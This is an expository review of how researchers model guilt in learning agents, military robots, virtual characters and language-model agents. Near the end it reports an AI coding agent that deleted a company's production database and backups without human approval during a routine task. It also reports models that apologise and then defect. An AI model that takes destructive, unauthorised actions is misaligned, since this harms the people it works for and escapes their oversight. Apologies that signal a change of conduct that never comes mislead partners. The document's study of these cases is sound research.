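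In a follow-up, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) set η at 0.975. At that value, an apple worth 1 still counts for about half as much 27 steps later, and its value summed over every step of a long game is 40. With a guilt weight of 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone the whole time therefore loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 in guilt over an apple that earned it 1. If the others catch up within about 27 steps, it loses less than 1 and still gains from eating the apple. These figures leave out any discounting of later rewards. A leader can therefore learn to wait for the others, or to help them, even when the guilt weight is this small.

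### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms in two video-game-like worlds. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves, and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. They can punish each other with a beam that subtracts 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and each game starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent gains more by eating while others clean. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), human players faced the same incentives. A group did better if everyone contributed than if nobody did, but a player who free-rode while others contributed did even better.

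In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step, so regrowth takes about 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby, it takes about 200. An agent that strips a patch gains a few apples immediately but destroys the patch for everyone.

Learners without either term failed in both games. The two terms helped in different places:

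| | Guilt term | Envy term |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement; two of the five agents did most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Hughes and colleagues plot these improvements as learning curves but don't give numbers. They explain that in Cleanup, an agent that is ahead soon learns by trial and error that cleaning reduces its guilt, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. In Harvest, they say, the agent has to hold back, and its lead depends on where the apples happen to be, so guilt is a poor guide to which apples it should leave.

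In Harvest, envious agents curb overeating by fining greedy ones. Suppose an agent with an envy weight of 5 is ten apples behind each of the four others. Envy lowers its reward by 50 at every step. If it fines one of them, that gap disappears, but the other three grow from 10 to 11 because issuing the fine also takes 1 from the agent. The loss from envy falls to 41.25 per step. Greedy agents are fined as soon as they overeat, and they learn to stop. But Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient, because the group loses so much of its harvest to fines.

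Timing matters for both terms. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that guilt and envy work partly by giving the agent an early warning. An agent learns easily from a penalty that immediately follows an act, but it has trouble connecting an empty field with something it did hundreds of steps earlier.

The guilt term also depends on other agents cooperating, so it can sustain cooperation but can't easily start it. In a simplified version of the argument, a defector loses β times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the group average. If nearly everyone defects, the average is close to a defector's payoff, so there is hardly any guilt. Cooperation is better in the short term only when the share of cooperators exceeds 1/β, which is half the group at β = 2.

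### A re-test in 2026

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained the same kind of agent with a newer learning algorithm. They used five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest, let them see the whole map, and tuned the weights separately for each game. The table gives apples minus fines per game, averaged over eight training runs:

| Agents | Cleanup, whole group | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, whole group |
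|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Envy and guilt, as in Hughes and colleagues | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Rewarded when others earn more | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Envy and guilt, with estimates and a look-ahead | 1,353 | 251 | 271 |

The Cleanup result holds up well, as the group earned almost four times as much with the envy and guilt terms as without them. The Harvest result is less reliable. Its average of −1,935 is very uncertain, with an interval of more than 4,500 either way, but a second measure varied little between runs. This measure roughly equals the average payoff when all agents earn the same and falls towards zero when some earn nothing. It was 0.2 with envy and guilt and 30 without them. The agents with envy and guilt had either almost stopped harvesting or were fining one another.

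The group size, the algorithm and the agents' view of the map all differ from the original, so this result doesn't cleanly refute it. The failure also seems to come from envy rather than guilt. One envious agent in a group of five can police the others, but if all seven agents have a reason to fine each other, each fine may provoke more.

In Cleanup, though, a strong guilt penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating altogether, and the tuning settled on a weak one. Mohamed and colleagues think the running totals mislead the agents. An agent that has just cleaned looks far behind one that has just eaten, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. The researchers therefore added a look-ahead, which credits each agent with what it can expect to earn soon.

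They also removed the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used what it had learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. With both changes, the group earned more and each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning. When agents could see only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiments, the look-ahead made things worse because it relied on whatever the window showed, and agents reacted to gaps that didn't exist.

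The agents in the third row of the table have no guilt and instead gain when others do. They produced the most apples in Cleanup, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Guilt isn't the best intrinsic reward if the aim is total output, but agents with guilt share the work more evenly.

How evenly guilt leads agents to share a burden depends on how long they remember being ahead. In the five-agent game Escape Room, three agents must each give up 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Learners without a social term earned about nothing. With a guilt weight of 1 and no envy, the group earned the maximum of 17 in every run, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. The running totals restart with each game, so an agent that left in the last game incurs no guilt penalty for it in the next. Mohamed and colleagues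 added a ledger that carried over between games and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the task of pulling the lever in all eight runs, but the group's earnings fell to about 13.

### Three triggers, one of which needs a wrong

This reward penalizes unequal outcomes whatever caused them, so an agent can be penalized for being ahead even when it has done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues show this with a small game in which all the apples start in one agent's room. That agent can press a button to send the apples it hasn't eaten to the other agent. Agents with the guilt term often pressed the button, even though they had cheated nobody and pressing it could only reduce what they earned.

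Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tie guilt to disappointment instead. Their agent keeps track of what it thinks its partner will do, and of what it thinks the partner expects from it. From these beliefs it works out φ, the payoff it thinks the partner is counting on. If the partner actually gets r, the agent's guilt is

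$$\theta \max(0,\ \varphi - r)$$

where θ is its sensitivity to guilt. The idea comes from the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg.

Nguyen and colleagues used stag hunts. In one version, two stag hunters get 40 each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If only one hunts stag, it gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 30. Suppose an agent thinks its partner has an 80% chance of hunting stag, and thinks the partner expects the same of it. The partner is then counting on 31.2. Suppose also that the partner in fact hunts hare. With θ = 200, the value Nguyen and colleagues chose, the agent's options are:

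| Agent hunts | Agent earns | Partner gets | Guilt | Agent's reward after guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 20 | 20 | 2,240 | −2,220 |
| Stag | 0 | 30 | 240 | −240 |

The agent prefers a payoff of zero to disappointing a partner that has just abandoned it. It incurs some guilt even when it hunts stag, because the partner gets slightly less than it expected.

The design removes hare hunting as a stable outcome if the partner is counting on more than 20 and θ is greater than 20/(φ − 20), which is 2 when φ is 30. At θ = 200, any φ above 20.1 is enough. But if the agent thinks its partner is counting on 20 or less, hunting hare together causes no guilt, so the agent can keep doing it however large θ is.

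Guilt-averse agents that updated their beliefs about their partner's expectations learned to hunt stag from more starting points than those that didn't. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the belief-updating agents with inequity-averse agents on a 4 × 4 grid. The two kinds did about equally well when they started near the stag, but the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster when they started near the hares. Most of these tests paired agents of the same kind, and every game was a form of stag hunt, where hunting stag with another stag hunter is already the best choice. The results therefore provide little evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating a cooperator is profitable.

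The third trigger is a broken norm. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) built several kinds of moral learner and paired them with one another and with a selfish learner for 10,000 rounds. Their deontological agent loses 5 whenever it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. This is close to the social guilt of Pereira and colleagues, except that the partner's remorse doesn't affect the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

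The deontological agent's reward consists only of the penalty and doesn't include its earnings in the game. The exact size of the penalty therefore matters less than it seems, because any loss is worse than none. After a partner defects, neither move brings a penalty, so the reward gives the agent no reason to retaliate or to cooperate.

A partner could exploit this by alternating between cooperation and defection. If the agent happens to cooperate whenever it has no penalty to avoid, the partner earns 3 and 4 alternately. It averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation, while the agent averages 2.

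The next table sets the three triggers side by side:

| Situation | Being ahead | Letting someone down | Breaking a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets 10 by luck, and its partner gets the 2 it expected | Guilt | None | None |
| The agent cooperates, but its partner defects and gets less than it hoped | None | Guilt | None |
| The agent cheats a partner that has always cooperated | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt |
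| Both defect, as both always have and both expected | None | None | None |

In the ordinary sense of the word, only the third situation is a clear case for guilt. The norm penalty fits that sense best, but a designer must specify in advance which acts are wrong. This is easy in a game with two moves, but in Cleanup the designer would have to decide how much cleaning each agent owes. The other two triggers need no such rule, which is a large part of their appeal. Researchers have since used such norm penalties to fine-tune language models.

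### Exploited agents and evolved rewards

In all three designs, the researchers set the weights, and the agents can't change them. A learner with no guilt term can exploit these agents. In Cleanup, it stays in the apple field while the others clean. They can't keep the apples from it, and it loses no reward for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and that cooperation in Cleanup needs a population made up largely of them. Tennant and colleagues likewise note that earlier prosocial learners did badly when they met other types. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, a later paper by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, moves from pairs to mixed populations.

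So what would happen if caring agents had to compete for survival? Wang and colleagues let selection set the intrinsic reward. They trained a population of 50 agents, five to a game. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a very small neural network that took in the running totals of all five players. The agents learned how to act during their games, while the reward networks changed slowly by mutation and selection. Wang and colleagues tried three arrangements:

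| How selection worked | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own reward network; random groups; selection on the agent's own earnings | No better than learners without an intrinsic reward | Moderately better |
| The same, but cooperative agents play with other cooperative agents | Very good | Very good |
| All five players share a reward network; random groups; selection of networks on the group's total | As good as the hand-set envy and guilt | As good as the hand-set envy and guilt |

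Learners without an intrinsic reward earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

The first row is what we would expect from the evolutionary models when an agent's concern for others mainly benefits its neighbours. The second row depends on selective matching, which the program enforces by ranking agents on how much they have recently cleaned or held back. Because the ranking is based on conduct rather than displays, a mimic cannot exploit it.

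The third row shows the most impressive result, but I don't think it solves the problem of exploitation. All five players in a game have the same reward network, so a caring agent never meets a selfish one. Selection therefore acts on whole groups, much as in the group selection that Deem and Ramsey propose for guilt. An open system, where anyone can add an agent with a different reward, would lack this protection.

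Selection also didn't clearly produce guilt. In Cleanup, the networks that did best were simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret them as finding other agents' rewards rewarding. That is closer to sympathy than to guilt, and it resembles the reward of the agents in the third row of Mohamed and colleagues' results, which produced the most apples there. In Harvest, selection produced a more complicated network with two large weights of opposite sign. A designer who sets a guilt term by hand for both games is probably choosing the wrong reward for at least one of them.

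### Learners with moods, and learners with no guilt at all

An agent that can overrule its own feelings might avoid exploitation. Naked Science's *Выиграть — не значит быть довольным* ("Winning doesn't mean being content") describes such an agent, which Dmitry Pavlyuchenkov and Dmitry Gubanov presented at EUMAS 2026, a European conference on multi-agent systems. After each round, the agent rates the outcome for material gain, fairness, how well its partner treated it, and how vulnerable its own move left it. Changes in these ratings affect its mood and fatigue. A fast system proposes an impulsive action, and the agent carries it out if the emotion is strong enough. Otherwise, a slower system can accept or cancel the action. Both systems are neural networks that learn from reward.

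Pavlyuchenkov and Gubanov ran each pairing 20 times for 200 rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defected, an agent with both systems, which could overrule itself, cooperated in 18.2% of rounds in the first third of the match and 3.0% in the last third. A purely emotional agent's cooperation rose from 37.9% to 42.4%. At the donation game's usual cost of 1, the emotional agent would lose about 0.42 a round by the end, and the agent with both systems would lose about 0.03.

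This experiment hardly tests guilt, because the fairness rating falls when payoffs are unequal in either direction and so mixes envy with guilt. The experiment also doesn't separate the fairness rating's effect from that of the other ratings or of mood. The agent with both systems didn't do better in every game. In a game where two players must agree on one of two options, a pair of these agents agreed in only about 28% of rounds, while two tit-for-tat players agreed every time.

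Learners may not need an emotion to cooperate in a repeated game. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies purely selfish learners that have no guilt term and whose strategies respond to a partner's last move. When they all learned at the same rate, they ended up defecting unconditionally and earned almost nothing. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the maximum possible.

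This affects how we read the results on guilt, because most of these experiments compare guilty agents with selfish learners that fail. In a repeated game between two players, a different spread of learning rates might be enough to make the selfish learners succeed. Cleanup is harder because an agent can't clean for one partner and refuse another. It therefore can't simply play generous tit-for-tat, and there is more need for a guilt term.

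## Guilt in robot and machine-ethics architectures

A designer can write guilt directly into the program that controls an agent, rather than letting it evolve or using it to shape what the agent learns. Arkin and Ulam (2009) did this for an armed robot in *An ethical adaptor*, and thought the method could also suit robots that care for the elderly. *Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the design more fully.

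### How the adaptor works

The adaptor is a second safeguard. The first is a separate program called the ethical governor, which checks the action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement before the robot fires. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The governor also predicts how much unintended damage a permitted attack will do.

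After an attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor raises the robot's guilt level, V, if the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set tolerance. Criticism from operators can raise it too. The update rule is

$$V \leftarrow V + a\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sigma_k h_k + \tau - \theta\right)$$

Here h_k is the amount of harm of type k and σ_k is its weight. Operator input sets τ, and θ is an allowance fixed for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission gets more important. Arkin and colleagues adapted the rule from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, in which a similar expression gives the log-odds that a person feels guilty.

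V can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. (If θ were larger than the rest of the bracket, the formula would lower V, so a program would have to treat the negative change as zero.) Each class of weapon has its own threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. When V passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. When V reaches its maximum, the adaptor switches off every weapon, and the robot can do only work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened.

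Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated helicopter that carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The adaptor added up the harm as follows:

| Type of harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
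| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The last two amounts measure how far the prediction fell short, and both deaths together count as one step. The total is 77, and the mission was of medium importance, so a was 0.75 and guilt rose by 57.75. The calculation leaves out τ and θ, which is equivalent to setting them to zero. The increase in guilt was enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more noncombatants than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switched off all the weapons.

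Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and describe the demonstration as a proof of concept. It shows that the program follows its rules, but not that it would save lives. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. On a mission of high importance, *a* would be 0.5 and the first attack would add only 38.5, so disarming the robot would take three attacks with that outcome instead of two.

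The trigger also compares the damage with the robot's prediction. An attack that killed as many noncombatants as predicted would add no guilt under this test. A robot could therefore avoid guilt by always predicting heavy damage, although the governor would then allow it fewer attacks.

### A restriction instead of a penalty

Pereira and colleagues borrowed the counter and threshold from this design and added the guilt cost, γ. Arkin and Ulam's robot has no payoff to lose, and its guilt doesn't decrease. The adaptor removes some of the robot's options, and any resulting loss falls on the mission and the people who ordered it.

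The robot doesn't need a penalty because it can't choose to reoffend with a weapon that no longer works. In the model with social guilt, γ had to exceed c to keep out agents that showed remorse and then cheated again. The adaptor prevents reoffending directly, but only with the weapons it has switched off, and the helicopter went on to kill more civilians with the weapons it still had.

Arkin and Ulam's robots don't compete or copy one another, so nothing in the design selects for or against guilt. But buyers and commanders who judged robots by the number of targets destroyed would have a reason to raise the guilt limits or choose robots without an adaptor. An enemy that knew the rule could also try to disarm a robot by keeping civilians close to likely targets.

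### Norms and apologies

Researchers have also proposed using emotions to keep order in groups of software agents. Many systems handle social norms without emotions. *Noe: Norm Emergence and Robustness Based on Emotions in Multiagent Systems* (2021) describes a later alternative that aims to use emotions to help norms emerge and remain robust. The paper contrasts this approach with systems such as BOID, in which an agent weighs obligations alongside its beliefs, intentions and desires, and Gavel, which chooses a sanction to suit the context. It also mentions an architecture by Argente and colleagues that combines a model of emotion with a model of norms.

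In *Emotion-based norm enforcement and maintenance in multi-agent systems*, Fix, von Scheve and Moldt (2006) start from theories that emotion helps people internalise and follow social norms. They use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between states when set conditions hold, to model how norms emerge and persist. They want control structures that can adapt as the group changes.

Guilt would fit this approach as a reaction to breaking an internalised norm. It would make the agent more likely to comply next time, and could do so even if no one else noticed the guilt. Anger at someone else's offence, by contrast, can enforce a norm only if the offender notices the anger. Von Scheve, Moldt and colleagues (2006) add that unintentional behaviour can also serve a social function. Frank's blush is an example.

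*Guilt for Non-Humans*, by Pereira and colleagues, proposes giving each agent a guilt parameter of zero or one. An agent with a value of one is more likely to apologise after defecting, and pays extra when it does. Its guilt is private, but its partner sees the larger payment and forgives more readily. The proposal also allows for agents that anticipate guilt before they act.

Whether the larger payment is worthwhile depends on how much future cooperation the offender could lose. Suppose guilt adds 0.5 to an apology and raises the chance of forgiveness from 80% to 90%. If nine rounds worth 1 each remain, the extra payment gains the agent 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it pays. If four rounds remain, it gains only 0.4. An agent whose guilt is either on or off would pay the extra 0.5 in both cases.

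To test the proposal, Pereira and colleagues suggest starting with equal numbers of guilty and guiltless agents and letting agents copy each other's guilt along with their strategies. They would look first for the best level of guilt and then for the best level of forgiveness. Finding a best level would require a graded scale instead of a parameter that can only be zero or one. The paper offers a hypothesis and reports no simulations.

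They also say that guilt doesn't require a humanlike body. This is true when guilt is a rule about payments, but a robot or virtual character that deals with people could use a face to show its guilt.

### People playing against virtual faces

A series of experiments on virtual characters tested whether such displays affect human players. *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, from 2009, argues that people need to know who is willing to cooperate, and that a display of moral emotion suggests that someone cares about others' welfare. In the same line of work, *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making* treats a display of guilt as an apology that signals regret and helps avert reprisals.

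de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *Reverse Appraisal*, had people play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of two computer agents with animated faces. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 2, plus 4 points for each player in every round. All the agents chose their moves in the same way. They followed a fixed sequence for five rounds, with one defection, and then played tit-for-tat. They differed only in the emotion they showed after each round:

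| Result of the round | Cooperative agent | Competitive agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Joy | Neutral | Neutral |
| Participant exploits the agent | Anger | Anger | Neutral |
| Agent exploits the participant | Neutral | Joy | Neutral |
| Both defect | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

In the first experiment, 48 people played the cooperative agent and the control agent. De Melo and colleagues excluded ten who never saw the cooperative agent show joy. It showed joy only after mutual cooperation, so these ten had never reached mutual cooperation with it. The other 38 cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the cooperative agent and 24.3% with the control agent, a difference of about two and a half rounds in 25. De Melo and colleagues say that including the ten would have given the same pattern.

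The order of play mattered a lot:

| Order | Participants | Cooperation with first agent | Cooperation with second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent, then control agent | 13 | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Control agent, then cooperative agent | 25 | 25.9% | 39.4% |

In their first encounter, people cooperated no more with the cooperative agent than with the control agent. The expressive face increased cooperation only when it followed a blank one. de Melo and colleagues compare this to the "good cop, bad cop" effect, in which people cooperate more with a friendly opponent after facing a tough one. A person who deals with only one robot might therefore respond much less to its displays, though the groups in this comparison were small.

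In the second experiment, 38 people played the competitive agent and the control agent. After eight exclusions, the cooperation rate was 23.2% with both agents. A third experiment, with 51 participants, compared the cooperative and competitive agents. People cooperated more with the cooperative agent when they had played the competitive one first.

None of these agents showed regret. When the cooperative agent exploited someone, which is when guilt would be appropriate, its face stayed neutral. The experiments show that expressions of joy and anger can affect cooperation, and that the effect depends on what the agent seems pleased or angry about. A direct test of guilt would compare a neutral face with a remorseful one after the agent defected, and keep every other display the same.

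The results also show how a mimic might succeed, since people sometimes cooperated more because of the faces even though the faces gave them no extra information about the agent's next move. But the effect seems to depend on the agent's strategy. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) found that displays raised or lowered cooperation with agents that played generous strategies, but had no effect when the agent played an extortionate strategy, one designed to end up ahead whenever its partner cooperates.

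*Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) found that people's cooperation depended on their opponent's initial reputation, past behaviour and emotion expressions. Participants also used expressions when judging third parties, and could forgive a defector or penalise a cooperator because of the emotion it showed. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) returns to evolutionary models to study how emotional displays affect cooperation based on reputation.

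### Guilt or a fault counter?

An engineer could object that the ethical adaptor is an ordinary fault counter. Like many machines, it adds up weighted errors and switches equipment off at set limits, and the robot would behave the same if V were renamed "accumulated fault score". Arkin and colleagues partly accept this, stating that "guilt" refers only to the variable and doesn't imply that the robot experiences anything.

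They justify calling the variable "guilt" by its function. Guilt in people concerns a specific act and leads to constructive change, and they want the robot's guilt to make it less likely to repeat a similar error. But the adaptor keeps a single weighted total, which distinguishes a damaged building from a dead civilian only by the weight given to each. The adaptor also doesn't repair anything or compensate anyone.

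The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" more strictly, as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations so that it won't repeat a mistake. The adaptor doesn't meet this definition. After the first attack in the simulation, the helicopter changed its weapon but not the way it predicted civilian casualties, and its next prediction was also too low. A robot that corrected its predictions might not have fired the second time. Arkin and colleagues planned to let a post-mission review add new prohibitions, but they had not built that part by 2012.

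The objection is largely right about the prototype, but it wouldn't apply to every design. The term "guilt" would fit the variable better if it identified the act that went wrong and changed the judgement that led to it.

### Acting before the harm

The adaptor also reacts only after someone has been hurt. Arkin and colleagues can reply that the governor is meant to prevent harm and the adaptor handles cases the governor gets wrong. They argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected events is better than one that can't. That is reasonable as long as commanders don't use the adaptor to justify riskier attacks.

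A robot could instead estimate its future guilt before firing, as Pereira and colleagues suggest agents might. Suppose a bomb has a 20% chance of causing one more step of civilian casualties than predicted, and a missile has a 5% chance. With the weight of 50 and a = 0.75, the expected guilt from this source is 7.5 for the bomb and about 1.9 for the missile. The robot could then choose the missile, or hold its fire if 1.9 was too much.

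This would require an estimate of how often the robot's predictions are wrong. It would also require different weights. The prototype gives friendly casualties infinite weight, so even a tiny chance of one would make the expected guilt infinite, and the robot could never fire.

### Who gets the blame

A third worry is that a "guilty" robot could draw blame away from the people who built or deployed it. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports a survey that gives some grounds for this. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal mistakes, and soldiers most, but 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. Forty-nine percent thought that guilt would be beneficial in a military robot.

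The survey closed in October 2007, before Arkin and Ulam published the adaptor, so it can't show whether guilt changes whom people blame. Its respondents were also mostly young men from the United States and Western Europe. An experiment could give two groups the same accident report, with the variable called "guilt" in one version and "fault score" in the other. If readers of the first version blamed the commander less, designers would have a good reason to avoid the word "guilt".

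As a partial safeguard, Arkin's designs require an operator who overrides the adaptor to explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. The adaptor's records could also help investigators, because they would contain both the predicted and the actual damage. Investigators would need the raw figures as well as the guilt level, because the robot records half as much guilt for the same deaths when a commander rates the mission as highly important rather than of low importance.

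### Development since 2009

None of these accounts describes the adaptor in use outside simulation. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use Arkin's system.

Arkin's later work on moral emotions moved from the battlefield to robots that interact with people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how a robot should choose when different ethical theories recommend different actions. In the project's approach, moral emotions help settle the conflict. The paper explains the motivation and approach but doesn't present a finished system.

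## Guilt-like behaviour in language-model agents

Arkin and colleagues had to program guilt into their robot, but a language model can already draw on a great deal of human writing about guilt, because its developers first train it to predict human-written text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that representing what people feel probably helps a model predict what they will say or do. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and a good human assistant apologises after a mistake.

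A language-model agent can apologise without losing any payoff, and the apology doesn't constrain its next move. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that it wiped the data without human approval to fix a problem during a routine task, then wrote an apology. The apology didn't restore the data, and it gave no assurance about the next agent to run on the same model, since a conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

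A plain test can separate such apologies from guilt-like behaviour:

- Does the agent bear a cost for what it did?
- Does it change its conduct?
- Does it do both when nobody is watching?

Asking whether an agent gives up some payoff to make amends rules out apologies that sacrifice nothing, and asking whether its conduct changes afterwards rules out agents that make amends and then reoffend. An agent that makes amends only to avoid retaliation would not do so when unobserved.

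### What agents do after they apologise

Besides the compensation experiment described earlier, Ufeoshi and colleagues ran 8,160 trials with free apologies. In each trial, two copies of a model were told how they had supposedly played the last round. Both decided whether to apologise, read each other's messages and chose their next move.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 also apologised after its partner had exploited it. In all 30 such trials without earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the game where cooperating still left each player with five penalty points. Some of its apologies may therefore be a response to a bad outcome rather than to its own conduct.

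The next table covers trials in which one copy exploited the other and then apologised. It shows how often each copy cooperated in the next round, first after free apologies and then after apologies with a payment.

| Model | Free apology: offender cooperates | Free apology: victim cooperates | Trials with a payment | Average payment | After payment: offender cooperates | After payment: victim cooperates |
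|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini do well on conduct, but they apologised so consistently that there are hardly any trials without an apology for comparison, and they might have cooperated anyway. Claude does allow a comparison. When it had exploited its partner and didn't apologise, it cooperated in only 41% of trials. With Mistral, an apology could even be a sign of less cooperation. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't.

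The stated reason for an apology was also a poor guide to whether cooperation followed. When the offender gave "repair trust" as its reason and both copies of the model had a record of an earlier round, mutual cooperation followed about 74% of the time with Claude and 23% with Mistral. Some messages look more like confusion than deceit, such as one in which Claude described mutual defection as cooperation.

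The payments were large enough to matter by the standards of the apology models. In two of the three payoff schemes, exploiting a cooperator saved an agent 2 points, so a payment of 3.5 exceeded the gain. In the third, it saved 5. But Claude's payments weren't a sign of better conduct. Both copies cooperated in three of the 14 trials in which it paid, and in nine of the 16 in which it only apologised.

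Two features of the design make it hard to call any of this guilt. The researchers assigned the original defection, so the agents apologised for moves they had not chosen. Also, when an agent gave up points, such as 5 points, this only changed a number in its next prompt and did not affect later payoffs, because each trial ended after the next move.

### Whether agents forgive

Gemini agents in the role of victim cooperated less than half the time after a free apology, although the offenders nearly always did. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a study in which older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) favoured cooperation only when their opponent seldom defected. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, cites evidence that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and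 language models.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested whether a show of regret helps. Language models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with virtual faces. Cooperative faces showed regret after exploiting the model and joy after mutual cooperation. Competitive faces did the reverse. The strategies behind the faces were either generous or extortionate.

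Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with the cooperative faces than with the competitive ones. In an analysis that also included human players, the average cooperation rate was 54.6% with cooperative faces and 43.6% with competitive ones. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 mostly responded to what their partners did, cooperating in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The faces made no overall difference to these newer models, though Gemini 3 responded to them slightly.

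In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted a partner's face as showing "genuine remorse" but defected anyway, explaining that it would cooperate again if the partner did. An agent that faked remorse would gain little from such a player. However, the experiment always paired regret with joy, so it can't show the effect of regret alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also came close to guilt-like behaviour. After exploiting a partner in round one, it cooperated in round two even though it predicted retaliation, and described the move as a signal of remorse. If the partner had retaliated, the model would have earned 2 points instead of 3.

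But a selfish player could have made the same choice. Mutual cooperation earned 5 points a round and mutual defection earned 3, so one round of restored cooperation would more than make up for the lost point. Gemini 3 made the same move in the same condition, and its stated reason was the 19 rounds still to come. De Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

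### Telling an agent that it feels guilty

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language-model agents in repeated dilemmas often failed to act morally even when given a moral context, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoff. A prompted emotion might have more effect. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models give emotion priority over cost when they enforce fairness, but the emotion involved is anger at someone else's offence. An earlier study of prompted emotions by Mozikov and colleagues covered anger and happiness but not guilt.

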